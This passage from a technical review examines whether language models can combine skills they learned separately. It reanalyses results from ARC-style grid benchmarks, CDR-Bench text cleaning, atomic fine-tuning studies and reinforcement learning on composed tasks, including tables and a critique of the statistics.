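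Unlike the Compositional-ARC prompt, these prompts did not explain that the operations could be combined. A prompt with 60 single-operation examples and five combined ones may also lead a model to expect that one operation is normally enough. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models recognise that a task combines skills than of whether they can carry out the combination. Liu and colleagues' remedy fits this reading. They rewrote each single-operation example as a combined example with a missing step, marked by a special symbol, so that the model could see where in the sequence each skill belonged. This improved accuracy, whereas adding ordinary worked steps to the combined examples did not reliably help.

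Many of the models tested belong to the first two generations of Llama, so the result is weaker evidence about current models. But it exposes a weakness in a common way of testing combination. Demonstrating the parts in the prompt, as Compositional-ARC does, may make the task harder by giving the model several incomplete rules to copy.

### Following operations in a stated order

A model that is told exactly what to do doesn't have to infer the rule. *CDR-Bench* (2026) gives models explicit instructions for cleaning up text, such as removing links, expanding abbreviations in scientific documents or deleting repeated sentences. A program carries out the same steps to produce the correct output, and an answer counts only if it matches that output, ignoring blank lines and surrounding spaces.

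Some steps are filters that decide whether to keep a text, and the result can depend on when they run. Suppose a 120-character text includes a 30-character link, and the instructions are to remove links and reject any text shorter than 100 characters. The text passes if the length check comes first, but fails if the link is removed first, because only 90 characters remain.

The benchmark's main results come from models with extended reasoning switched off. They had three attempts at each task, each with a differently worded instruction, and one success was enough. GPT-5.4's scores were typical of the pattern:

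| Task | GPT-5.4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rewriting step | 30.30% |
| One filter | 88.10% |
| Several rewriting steps, in a fixed order | 22.74% |
| Several rewriting steps, where changing the order changes the result | 13.99% |
| Filter before the rewriting steps | 62.04% |
| Filter among the rewriting steps | 25.03% |
| Filter after the rewriting steps | 14.97% |

The fall from 30% to 23% does not support the claim in *CDR-Bench* that composition is a bottleneck. If GPT-5.4's errors were independent, a 30% success rate on single steps would give about 9% for two steps and less than 3% for three. It scored well above that, probably because some texts are easy for every step and because the single-step tasks include operations that rarely occur in the longer ones. The models also had not mastered the rewriting steps, since none scored above about 30% on them without worked examples in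 the prompt.

The effect of moving the filter is also smaller than it appears. When a filter rejects a text, the correct output is the text as it stood at that moment. A model that correctly rejects a text at the start can therefore copy it unchanged, but a model that rejects it at the end must first have done every rewriting step perfectly. The benchmark's thresholds are meant to reject about half the texts, so many tasks with an early filter require no rewriting. Much of the drop from 62% to 15% may come from the extra rewriting, even if models decide just as well late as early.

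A more informative comparison gives models the same text and the same rewriting steps in two different orders. GPT-5.4 got both versions right in 4.9% of cases, a figure that was bound to be low because the model solves only 14% of these tasks individually. No other model exceeded 2.8%. Of three models' wrong answers on the version with the less usual order, 59% were closer to the output for the usual order, and 39% were closer to the required output. The imbalance was strongest for Gemma 4, at 68% against 30%, and much weaker for GPT-5.4, at 55% against 43%. Some models thus tend to follow a familiar sequence even when the instructions specify another.

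Keeping track of intermediate results helps models combine operations. When prompted to identify which version of the text each important step applied to, Qwen3.6-35B solved 12.3% of filter tasks in all three positions, up from 3.7%. Extended reasoning raised its accuracy on individual filter tasks by nearly 20 points but helped less with the order of rewriting steps. So at least part of the apparent inability to combine operations comes from making the model produce a final text without writing down the intermediate texts.

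### What current ARC scores change

ARC scores have risen so much since 2024 that they bear directly on the original claim. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original ARC. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 has been fast even in the yearly competition, which limits how much computing power an entry can use. The best score on its private tasks was 24% in *ARC Prize 2025*, and Faisal reports that a year later four teams passed the 85% mark needed for the grand prize.

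ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. The system has to discover the rules, and even the goal, by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000. In a second setup, the model scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026), and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, according to Faisal. The winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

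The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the other preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. The model had been losing much of its earlier work, so someone who saw only the official result might have concluded that it couldn't combine its discoveries over a long game.

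The scores on the first two versions of ARC matter most for the claim that language models cannot compose grid operations. Wu and colleagues used ARC to test complex combinations because they believed that most of its tasks consist of ARAOC's six operations. If they are right about the tasks, a model that solves 97.5% of them must be able to combine those operations. Its average composition gap on them can be at most a few points, because the score predicted from its performance on the separate operations can't exceed 100%. If they are wrong, the low scores of 2024 were never good evidence about combining those six operations. Either way, the claim can't be justified as a general statement about language models, though it may still describe models of that time that had to write the output grid immediately.

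A high ARC score is a poor guide to whether a model can build a combined rule from examples of its parts, which is what Compositional-ARC tests. ARC puzzles show several examples of the complete rule, as does the comparison test on which o3-mini scored 64%. On the harder test, which shows examples of the parts but none of the full combination, o3-mini scored 0.53%.

The newest models in Wu and colleagues' original ARAOC results are from 2024. The newest general-purpose model in Mondorf and colleagues' original Compositional-ARC results is o3-mini, from January 2025, at its lowest reasoning setting. A frontier model from 2026 might well do much better on both benchmarks, because models have improved on ARC and written reasoning helps on other composed tasks. For Compositional-ARC, this is a prediction from related tests, because ARC always shows the whole rule.

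## Fine-tuning on the parts alone

If a model fails composed tasks because it is weak at the parts, training it on the parts alone should raise its accuracy on those tasks. Wu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B. They generated 500 new puzzles for each of ARAOC's six operations, fine-tuned the model on all 3,000, and tested it on ARAOC and on 100 ARC tasks.

### Better parts, no better on ARC

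They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and trains only a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices B and A, multiplied by a fixed number s:

```
new weights = W + s · B · A
```

Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. Wu and colleagues chose a width of 64, so B and A together contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. Training fewer numbers saves memory but limits how much the model can change, so full fine-tuning might have given different results.

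For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 400 other ARC tasks and another on both sets of puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each copy solved.

| Training | Move | Change Color | Copy | Mirror | Fill Internal | Scale | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 39 | 4 | 2 | 63 | 1 | 5 |
| Six operations | 13 | 98 | 14 | 27 | 97 | 78 | 2 |
| ARC tasks | 2 | 73 | 5 | 3 | 88 | 0 | 9 |
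| Both | 12 | 97 | 17 | 28 | 98 | 79 | 6 |

Training only on the atomic operations raised the model's score on each of them. On Scale, its score rose from 1% to 78%, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. But its ARC score fell from 5 to 2. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost some of its ability to combine operations.

The numbers are too small to show a loss. Both scores come from the same 100 tasks, so the comparison depends on the tasks that only one version of the model solved. If training made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either version, and the p-value is the chance that they would split at least as unevenly as they did. Wu and colleagues report just the totals, but the solved tasks can overlap in only three ways.

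| Solved by both versions | Solved only before training | Solved only after training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

Even in the last row, chance alone would produce a result this extreme at least one time in four. The data therefore show no gain from atomic-only training, but they don't prove a loss or rule out a small gain, because a model with a true success rate of 7% would still sometimes solve only two tasks out of 100.

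The improvement from 5 to 9 after training on ARC tasks could also be chance (p-value between 0.13 and 0.42). The largest difference is between the copy trained on ARC tasks, which scored 9, and the copy trained on the operations, which scored 2 (p-value between 0.02 and 0.07). This is weak evidence that training on composed tasks prepares a model better for ARC, because it comes from picking the largest of several differences.

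It is also unclear how much ARC should have improved. After training, the model was still poor at Move, Copy and Mirror, and the independence baseline for a puzzle that combines Move and Mirror was only 3.5%. The baseline was high only for puzzles built from Change Color, Fill Internal and Scale, at 74% for all three together. Many ARC tasks also require counting, comparing or choosing objects, which the 3,000 training puzzles did not cover. So the flat ARC score may reflect weak or missing skills as much as trouble combining them.

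### Which gains came from the operation itself

A model might score better on ARAOC after training just because it has learned to write grids correctly. To check, Wu and colleagues trained six more copies of Llama 3, leaving a different operation out of the training data each time. They trained each copy on 600 puzzles for each of the other five operations, keeping the total at 3,000, and then tested it on the omitted operation.

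| Operation tested | Before training | Trained on the other five | Trained on all six | Wrong grid size after training on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 1 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Change Color | 39 | 94 | 98 | 4 |
| Copy | 4 | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| Mirror | 2 | 5 | 27 | 81 |
| Fill Internal | 63 | 58 | 97 | 0 |
| Scale | 1 | 2 | 78 | 96 |

Nearly all of the gain on Change Color came without training on that task. Part of the gain probably came from learning the output format, because the untrained model had produced a grid of the wrong size in 17% of these puzzles. Fill Internal also gives practice in finding a new colour from the examples and painting cells with it.

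The gains on Scale, Mirror and Fill Internal did depend on training on the operation itself. Fill Internal gives the strongest evidence, because the copy that was not trained on it always produced a grid of the right size but still did no better than the model without fine-tuning, so learning the correct format was not enough. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training largely improved the model's grasp of the operations, which fits these three better than Change Color or Move.

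Move improved from 1% to 10% without any training on it, probably because Copy contains Move. But training on Move and the other operations left Copy at 6%, hardly above where it started. The Llama 3 models trained only on Move or only on Copy showed the same asymmetry, though this is a small case.

### Did the training teach inference?

Wu and colleagues conclude that atomic fine-tuning may help models understand operations but "does not enable them to infer such operations from in-context examples". Taken literally, this conclusion contradicts their results. ARAOC puzzles never name the operation, so a model that solves 78% of Scale puzzles must be able to infer from the examples that the rule is Scale. To solve Change Color puzzles, a model must also infer which colour to use.

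They could reply that a model trained on six operations only has to recognise which of the six rules applies. Scale is especially easy to recognise because it turns a three-by-three input into a nine-by-nine output. Working out an unfamiliar rule is much harder, and the copies tested on an operation they had not practised mostly failed, solving 2% of Scale puzzles and 5% of Mirror puzzles. Change Color is an exception, but the untrained model could already solve 39% of those puzzles.

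It is therefore safer to conclude only that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise and carry out the operations it was trained on, with little benefit for most others and no visible benefit for the mixed rules of ARC. This narrower conclusion better fits Wu and colleagues' comparison of the result to a model that learns an algorithm from one set of programming requests and then fails to transfer it to new kinds of request.

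### Arithmetic drills and word problems

*Laying the Foundation First?* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in language models on school maths. Two small models were trained on arithmetic and unit conversion, then given word problems that need both skills. The problems were adapted from GSM8K, with longer numbers in one version and more varied units in the other, so that weak skills would lead to more wrong answers.

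The arithmetic drills taught the models to multiply in written steps. For example, a model finds 12 × 43.5 by writing 12 × 40 + 12 × 3 + 12 × 0.5, then 480 + 36 + 6, and finally 522. The drills raised accuracy on multiplications of this kind, tested on their own, from 23% to 93%.

The next table shows accuracy on the harder word problems, in percent. The starting point is a model fine-tuned on ordinary GSM8K problems. "Worked problems" are GSM8K problems whose solutions include the calculation steps from the drills, so training on them is training on the composed task.

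| Training | LLaMA-2, long numbers | LLaMA-2, varied units | Mistral, long numbers | Mistral, varied units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems | 13.60 | 6.03 | 20.41 | 21.55 |
| Drills | 13.76 | 8.62 | 22.45 | 25.00 |
| Worked problems | 24.66 | 18.86 | 32.65 | 37.93 |
| Drills, then worked problems | 28.06 | 20.68 | 36.56 | 40.51 |

LLaMA-2 barely improved on problems with long numbers after the drills, from 13.60% to 13.76%, even though multiplication had been one of its main weaknesses. Adding a stage of worked problems brought it to 28.06%. Most of that improvement came from the worked problems, since training on them without the drills brought the model to 24.66%.

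The drilled model had learned to multiply by splitting a calculation into parts, but it did not do this in word problems, which may be why the drills did so little. In a problem about a salesman who sells 31 pairs of shoes at $25 each, it wrote 31 × 25 = 775 in a single step. After training on worked problems, it split the calculation into 31 × 20 + 31 × 5. Both answers are correct, but only the longer method is reliable for difficult numbers.

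The design of the drills may have contributed to this. To keep the models from forgetting how to solve word problems, Huang and colleagues mixed some ordinary ones into the drill stage, so the training was not purely atomic. The solutions to those problems give each result directly. The models thus practised multiplying step by step in drills and in one step in word problems, which may have taught them to treat the two as separate tasks. Even with worked problems in the prompt, the drilled LLaMA-2 scored only 13.61%.

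Training on whole problems again helped with the parts. Worked problems alone raised accuracy on the difficult multiplications from 23% to 41%, although the drills were far more effective. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this result, using made-up functions that transform strings of letters. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions that combine two or three functions gave better results than fine-tuning on single functions, both on new combinations and even on tasks with just one function.

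### A similar drop in robots

Robot-control models trained on single skills also do much worse when they have to combine them. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five such models on tasks that each isolate one skill, such as pushing a cube or picking up the blue one. They then tested the models on combinations missing from the training data, such as putting exactly two red cubes in a basket. On a single-arm robot, the best model averaged 83.3% on the skills that the combinations required but completed 15.8% of the combinations.

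Those two numbers measure different things. The 83.3% includes partial credit for progress through a task, and the combinations scored 30.4% on that measure. The model fully completed 46.2% of the physical tasks and 94.3% of the tasks that tested an instruction. Most combinations need one physical skill and two kinds of instruction, so the independence baseline is about 41%. That figure is rough because some skills are much harder than others, but this alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

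ATOM-Bench attributes 73.7% of this model's shortfall to composition, which is probably too much. Its formula compares the composed score with the average of the atomic scores, but even a model that combines skills perfectly should only match their product. If such a model had 80% accuracy on each of two skills and its errors were independent, it would succeed 64% of the time, and the formula would attribute 44% of its failures to composition.

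### Reasoning traces that can be joined

He and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on atomic tasks, like supervised fine-tuning, does not reliably transfer to composed tasks. Test-time training on Compositional-ARC did make new triples of changes solvable, but its examples already included pairs. A counterexample would have to improve accuracy on composed tasks without using any composed examples.

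Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, provide one. They noticed that a model trained on separate skills tends to write out the reasoning for one skill and stop. Their method changes only the format of the atomic training data. For combinations of two skills, it works as follows:

1. Take an atomic example with a question, a chain of thought and an answer.
2. Decide at random whether its reasoning should play the part of the opening step or the closing step.
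3. For an opening step, put a tag around the reasoning and answer that marks them as the start of a longer solution.
4. For a closing step, add a string of random letters after the question, inside the opening tag, as a stand-in for earlier reasoning. Then put the real reasoning and answer inside a closing tag.
5. Fine-tune one model on the rewritten examples for all the skills, or fine-tune a separate model for each skill and merge them by adding up the changes to their parameters.
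6. On a composed task, add the opening tag to the prompt and let the model write. Then add the closing tag and let it continue.

The string tasks used three skills: finding the next letter of the alphabet, joining letters together, and multiplying with the number that stands for a letter in the ASCII code, such as 97 for "a". A fourth test asked for a sentence that uses both a literary and a rhetorical device, which another language model graded. With at most 500 training examples per skill and no composed examples, Qwen2.5 7B achieved these scores, in percent:

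| Composed task | One model, ordinary data | One model, rewritten data | Merged models, ordinary data | Merged models, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter and multiplication | 3.6 | 96.3 | 70.4 | 95.4 |
| Joining and next letter | 60.9 | 63.3 | 54.8 | 19.2 |
| Joining and multiplication | 72.1 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Literary and rhetorical device | 42.0 | 49.0 | 29.8 | 39.6 |

The result improved from 3.6% to 96.3% because the model trained on ordinary data had been leaving out a step that it knew how to do. Its answers to this task always included the reasoning for multiplication but never the reasoning for both skills. With rewritten data, 98.9% of the answers included both.

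On the other tasks, the rewriting helped less, and with merged models it twice made results worse. Ordinary atomic-only training also worked better than expected from the earlier experiments. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 solved none of the problems that combine joining with the next letter, even with worked examples in the prompt. After ordinary training on the separate skills, it solved 60.9%. So atomic-only training can transfer immediately, at least when the question states the operations in words and the model can write out its steps, neither of which was true for ARAOC's models.

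Llama 2 7B, an older model, improved in all eight comparisons but remained weak. With one model for all skills, its scores on the three string tasks rose from 5.0%, 0.0% and 0.0% to 18.7%, 6.5% and 3.1%. The scores may have stayed low because random letters prepare a model for only part of the problem. They make the training examples more like the middle of a composed task, where the prompt already contains earlier reasoning, which ordinary atomic examples never do. But random letters contain no result to use, so a model must get the ability to use an answer from earlier text some other way. Qwen2.5 may have had more of that ability from the start.

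The method also helps the model during the test. Yin and colleagues assume the number of steps is known and add a tag for each one, so the model doesn't have to decide whether more work remains. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the prompt to continue rather than from the training data.

Gains were smaller on tasks less like the controlled ones. For combinations of three string skills, rewritten data raised accuracy from 82.3% to 86.7%. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Qwen2.5 scored 42.2% without fine-tuning, 44.6% after training on ordinary single-skill problems and 46.5% after training on rewritten ones. On problems that need five skills, the rewriting made no clear difference (23.4% against 24.0%). The skills in these problems are also harder to separate than joining letters and multiplying.

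### Immediate transfer and faster learning

Fine-tuning on the parts could help even if a model can't combine them immediately, because it might then need fewer composed examples to learn the whole task. A test that gives the model no composed examples to learn from would miss this benefit.

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (NeurIPS 2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained small LLaMA-type models from scratch on pointer-execution tasks, in which each word leads to another. In the sequence "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", the solver starts at "ab" and writes the word to its right, "xy". It then jumps to "ab4fq", because that word begins with "ab", and writes the word to its right, "wv7ql".

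The model writes only the neighbours. To continue, it has to find its last written word in the sequence, step left, follow the pointer to a new word, and step right. Thomm and colleagues created sub-tasks to train each of these steps, such as copying a sequence forwards or backwards and following pointers without neighbours. They then compared models trained on the sub-tasks together with the full task to models trained only on the full task. They repeated this comparison for three other tasks: a pointer task with counting, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the highest sum, and multi-digit multiplication.

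| Composed task | Composed examples | Accuracy with sub-tasks | Accuracy without sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers and neighbours | 500,000 | 93% | 74% |
| Pointers and neighbours | 1,000,000 | 97% | 98% |
| Pointers and counting | 1,000,000 | 74% | 68% |
| Pointers and counting | 2,000,000 | 91% | 98% |
| Highest sum | 50,000 | 85% | 84% |
| Highest sum | 200,000 | 99% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 200,000 | 65% | 56% |
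| Multiplication | 1,600,000 | 77% | 77% |

Training on the sub-tasks did not transfer immediately to the task with neighbours. The model saw 200,000 sub-task examples, which brought its accuracy on every sub-task to at least 91%, and then 100,000 examples of the whole task, but it still solved none of the composed problems. Sub-task training hardly sped up learning either. It raised some of the scores when there was less data, and the 19-point difference on the first task might be real, but each number comes from a single training run and the advantage disappears with more data. Thomm and colleagues conclude that the models were learning the whole task from scratch each time.

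Two further results suggest what was missing. A smaller model reached 98% with 300,000 examples when the researchers added training signals that made its middle layers predict the intermediate words. The larger model scored zero with the same number of examples. Learning the whole task also made a part easier again. After a model had learned the task with neighbours, it needed only 8,000 examples to reach 92% on a version that also requires writing out the matched words, compared with the 100,000 used in joint training.

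These models were small, with at most 150 million parameters, and had not been pretrained. Results were more encouraging with a pretrained model. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented people, then trained it to recall those facts and to find new ones in the prompt. A composed question requires both skills. For example, to find the occupation of a magazine editor's business partner, the model may have to read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the rest.

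Immediate transfer was again poor. Models trained on one skill answered 94% of recall questions and 99% of reading questions correctly when the question pattern was familiar. A model trained on both skills, but not on composed questions, answered only 35% of composed questions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on composed questions directly. On questions with kinds of relation that neither model had been trained on, the first model scored 24% and the second 18%, so training on composed questions had not produced a general ability to combine the skills.

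The atomic-only model then learned the composed task quickly, improving noticeably after just 50 composed examples. With 12,800, about 7% of the full set, its average over familiar and unfamiliar questions roughly matched that of the model trained on all 181,000. Without the atomic stage, a model trained on 10% or 20% of the composed questions performed only about as well as the atomic-only model had before it saw any. The atomic stage therefore reduces the number of composed examples needed, but it used about 91,000 examples of its own. That is still useful if a program can generate atomic examples in any quantity, as in Huang and colleagues' drills.

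Cheng and colleagues' model differed from the pointer models in several ways that could explain the contrast. It had already learned language, it wrote out its reasoning, and it learned the parts before the whole instead of alongside it. No experiment here varies these differences one at a time.

How often a model succeeds at the start also affects how much it can learn from composed tasks. Yin and colleagues gave their models up to 500 composed problems with final answers but no worked solutions. They fine-tuned each model on its own attempts that ended in the right answer, so a model that could already solve more of the problems had more correct attempts to learn from. On the task that combines the next letter with multiplication, Llama 2 rose from 16% to 72% when its atomic data had been rewritten, but fell from 2% to zero with ordinary atomic data. On joining and next letter, ordinary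 data worked better for merged Qwen2.5 models, which rose from 55% to 83% with ordinary data and from 19% to 34% with rewritten data.

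## Reinforcement learning on parts and on composed tasks

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no worked solutions, and neither did Yin and colleagues' last experiment. If this kind of training teaches a model to combine operations, nobody has to write out how to combine them.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new skills. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes both sides. Before language models, reinforcement learning systems usually started from scratch, so any skill they ended up with was new. A language model has already learned from its training text, and critics argue that reinforcement learning only makes it use its existing ways of reasoning more consistently. Their main evidence is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The model trained with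 reinforcement learning does better on a single attempt, but the original model tends to catch up as k grows, which suggests that it could already produce the right answers.

### What a model learns from right and wrong answers

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

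```
             score − average score of the group
advantage = ------------------------------------
            standard deviation of those scores
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, and each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 while each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

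This matters for composed tasks because they are often very hard at first. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt produces a mixed group of eight attempts 83% of the time. With a 1% chance it does so 8% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance, less than 1%. A model that almost never combines two operations correctly therefore gets almost no feedback on how to do it.

### Practice on one operation at a time

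He et al. directly compared training on atomic tasks alone with training on composed tasks, using five data structures: arrays, binary search trees, heaps, hash maps and Bloom filters. In an atomic task, the model performs a single insertion or deletion on one of these structures. In a composed task, it is given several operations and has to report only the final result. For example, the model might start with the array 1, 2, 3 and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the element at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions are counted from zero, so the answer is 2, 5, 4, 3.

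They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on atomic tasks and another on composed tasks. The structures held 5 to 10 items, and the composed tasks had 5 to 10 operations. The tests went up to 30. The results differed across the three levels of difficulty in their framework:

| Composed task | Gain from atomic-only training | Gain from composed-task training |
|---|---|---|
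| Insertions only | Marginal | Clear |
| Insertions and deletions mixed | Little or none | Clear |
| Building a segment tree, which branches and merges | Little, with accuracy soon near zero | Large, but accuracy still drops steeply with length |

The copy trained on composed tasks also did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on single operations. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in OLMo-3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested on mixed insertions and deletions. On those tasks, the Qwen model trained only on single operations performed close to the untrained one, however often the task switched between inserting and deleting.

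The segment tree gives the largest difference but is also the hardest to interpret. Each node stores four numbers about a stretch of the list, including the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. In the list −5, 3, 4, the run with the largest sum is 3, 4. This run crosses the split between the first two numbers and the last, so the solver can find it only by combining results from both halves.

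Building the tree for 30 numbers takes 147 uses of four skills, and the answer must be right at every node. If errors are independent, a model that gets each use right 98% of the time would succeed on 5% of such trees, rising to 23% at 99% accuracy and 86% at 99.9%. All the models scored near the maximum on the atomic tasks, where differences this small are hard to see. Some of the advantage of training on composed tasks could therefore come from making single steps more reliable.

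He and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the mixed tasks, using worked solutions that a program generated from templates. The model did well on tasks of the lengths it was trained on but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. The worked solutions showed every intermediate state, so missing information about the steps can't explain the drop.

Composed-task training helped much less when a task required a new skill. Models trained on search trees improved only modestly on a two-dimensional version that also required splitting points along a chosen direction. Gains were also modest on stories about clinic appointments and space travel that hid the same kinds of task in everyday language. But the models kept their advantage over the untrained model when only the shape of the trees or the density of the graphs changed.

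A small pilot on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can turn requests into calls to software functions, showed the same asymmetry. He and colleagues trained models on either 300 requests that needed one call or 300 that needed several. This is weaker evidence about combining skills, because many of the calls don't depend on each other. If a user asks for the weather in several cities, the model has to make enough calls, but it doesn't have to use the result of one in another.

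### Is equal training time a fair comparison?

Each copy of the model trained for 30 steps with 128 problems per step, or 3,840 problems in total. For the atomic-only copy, that meant 3,840 insertions and deletions. If the composed tasks were evenly spread between 5 and 10 operations long, the other copy practiced about 28,800, or 7.5 times as many.

The comparison is less lopsided when measured by feedback, because the composed-task copy got one grade for a whole sequence of operations, while the atomic-only copy got a grade for each operation. A fair test would train the atomic-only copy until its accuracy on composed tasks stopped rising.

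More training on atomic tasks would probably help where models still get single operations wrong. On the segment tree it would add little, because models near the ceiling solve most atomic tasks on every attempt, and the advantage on those tasks is zero. Yuan and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence, since their atomic-only training ran for about 600 steps.

### Learning to combine invented functions

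Yuan and colleagues made up 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. One of them, func_16, removes a letter if it repeats the one before. Another, func_15, puts brackets around every letter. The order matters:

```
func_15(func_16("aab"))  =  «a»«b»
func_16(func_15("aab"))  =  «a»«a»«b»
```

In the second line, the brackets separate the two a's, so func_16 finds nothing to remove.

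Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama 3.1 8B all 25 functions separately. The model solved problems with the definitions in view, and was then fine-tuned on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function did. They then split the functions into two sets, using one only for the second stage of training and the other only for the tests. To solve a composed test problem, the model therefore had to combine functions it had never practised combining.

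Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on pairs stayed below 25%. If errors on the two functions were independent, accuracy on pairs would be 81%, and even in the worst case it would be 80%. Errors on single functions can't explain a shortfall of more than 50 points, so the third premise of the argument holds here. The extra training time did not close the gap either.

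Training on pairs gave very different results:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

The model trained on pairs also reached about 15% on four functions, up from 1%. Its score of 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per function. At that rate, it would score 51% on three functions, almost twice its actual score. Longer strings may explain part of the shortfall. Func_15 triples the length of its input, so the last function in a chain may have to process a much longer string than any in the single-function problems.

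Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the responses to problems with three functions. After atomic-only training, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, for example by working out only one function, and more than a third misread it. After training on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

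The failure of fine-tuning on the same pairs is harder to explain. The model trained only on its own correct solutions over several rounds, whereas GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely. That difference may matter a lot when most attempts ignore the nesting. But fine-tuning on correct attempts helped some of Yin and colleagues' models, which were tested on the same two skills they had trained on. Yuan and colleagues instead required the model to combine functions from a separate set.

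### Transfer to a second task

Collecting composed tasks for every subject would be expensive, so Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine given whole numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 2, 3 and 4 can make 10 as 2 × 3 + 4. Some of the models had learned basic Countdown skills by fine-tuning, but none had been trained on Countdown with reinforcement learning.

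| Training | Countdown with three numbers |
|---|---|
| Basic skills in both tasks | About 17% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single string functions | About 20% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs | 35% |

A model trained on string pairs that never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely. The middle row shows that extra reinforcement learning alone can't explain most of the gain. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved only about 6% of problems, but the others were close to zero.

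It is less clear what transferred. The string task specifies which functions to apply and in what order, while in Countdown the solver has to find the operations. The model may have learned a general way to combine skills or a simpler habit, such as continuing to work after the first intermediate result, and either would help in both tasks.

These experiments also bear on the critics' argument about repeated attempts. For one or two functions, the starting model, without reinforcement learning, caught up as the number of attempts grew. For five functions, the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. A model with a 0.1% chance per attempt would solve a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, so a large gap at that point means that the starting model had almost no chance of solving many of the problems. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier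 studies missed such gains because they used problems that the starting model could already solve with enough attempts.

### Skills that have to merge

In the string problems, one operation finishes before the next begins. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a harder kind of combination in *OMEGA*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 500 problems for each of two maths skills, then gave it problems that draw on both. They avoided problems that a solver could answer by applying one skill and then the other.

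After training, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but training on most pairs of skills improved its score on the composed problems only slightly. A typical small gain was 6 percentage points. For one pair, the model trained on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of a polynomial (the values at which it equals zero). Its score did not improve on the composed problems, which asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

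An example from this pair shows how much the composed problem can add:

```
x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1  =  (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)
x⁴ − 3x² − 4      =  (x² + 1)(x² − 4)
```

The answer is x² + 1. The training problems on polynomials asked for real roots, but x² + 1 has none, so comparing the two polynomials' real roots would miss it. The solver needs to factor the polynomials or see that the usual method for whole numbers also works for polynomials, and neither kind of training problem required either step. A failure here may therefore reflect a missing skill, even though the model had practised both listed skills.

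Two pairs did better. Sun and colleagues then replaced one or both skills in the training data to see whether the choice of skills mattered. The table shows percent accuracy on the composed problems.

| Composed problems | Skills in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix rank with letter shuffling | Both original skills | 30 | 38 |
| | Matrix rank, pattern counting | 30 | 35 |
| | Common divisors, letter shuffling | 30 | 29 |
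| | Common divisors, linear equations | 30 | 12 |
| Polygon rotation with pattern counting | Both original skills | 5 | 20 |
| | Polygon rotation, distributing letters | 5 | 10 |
| | Basic geometry, pattern counting | 5 | 7 |
| | Common divisors, linear equations | 5 | 2 |

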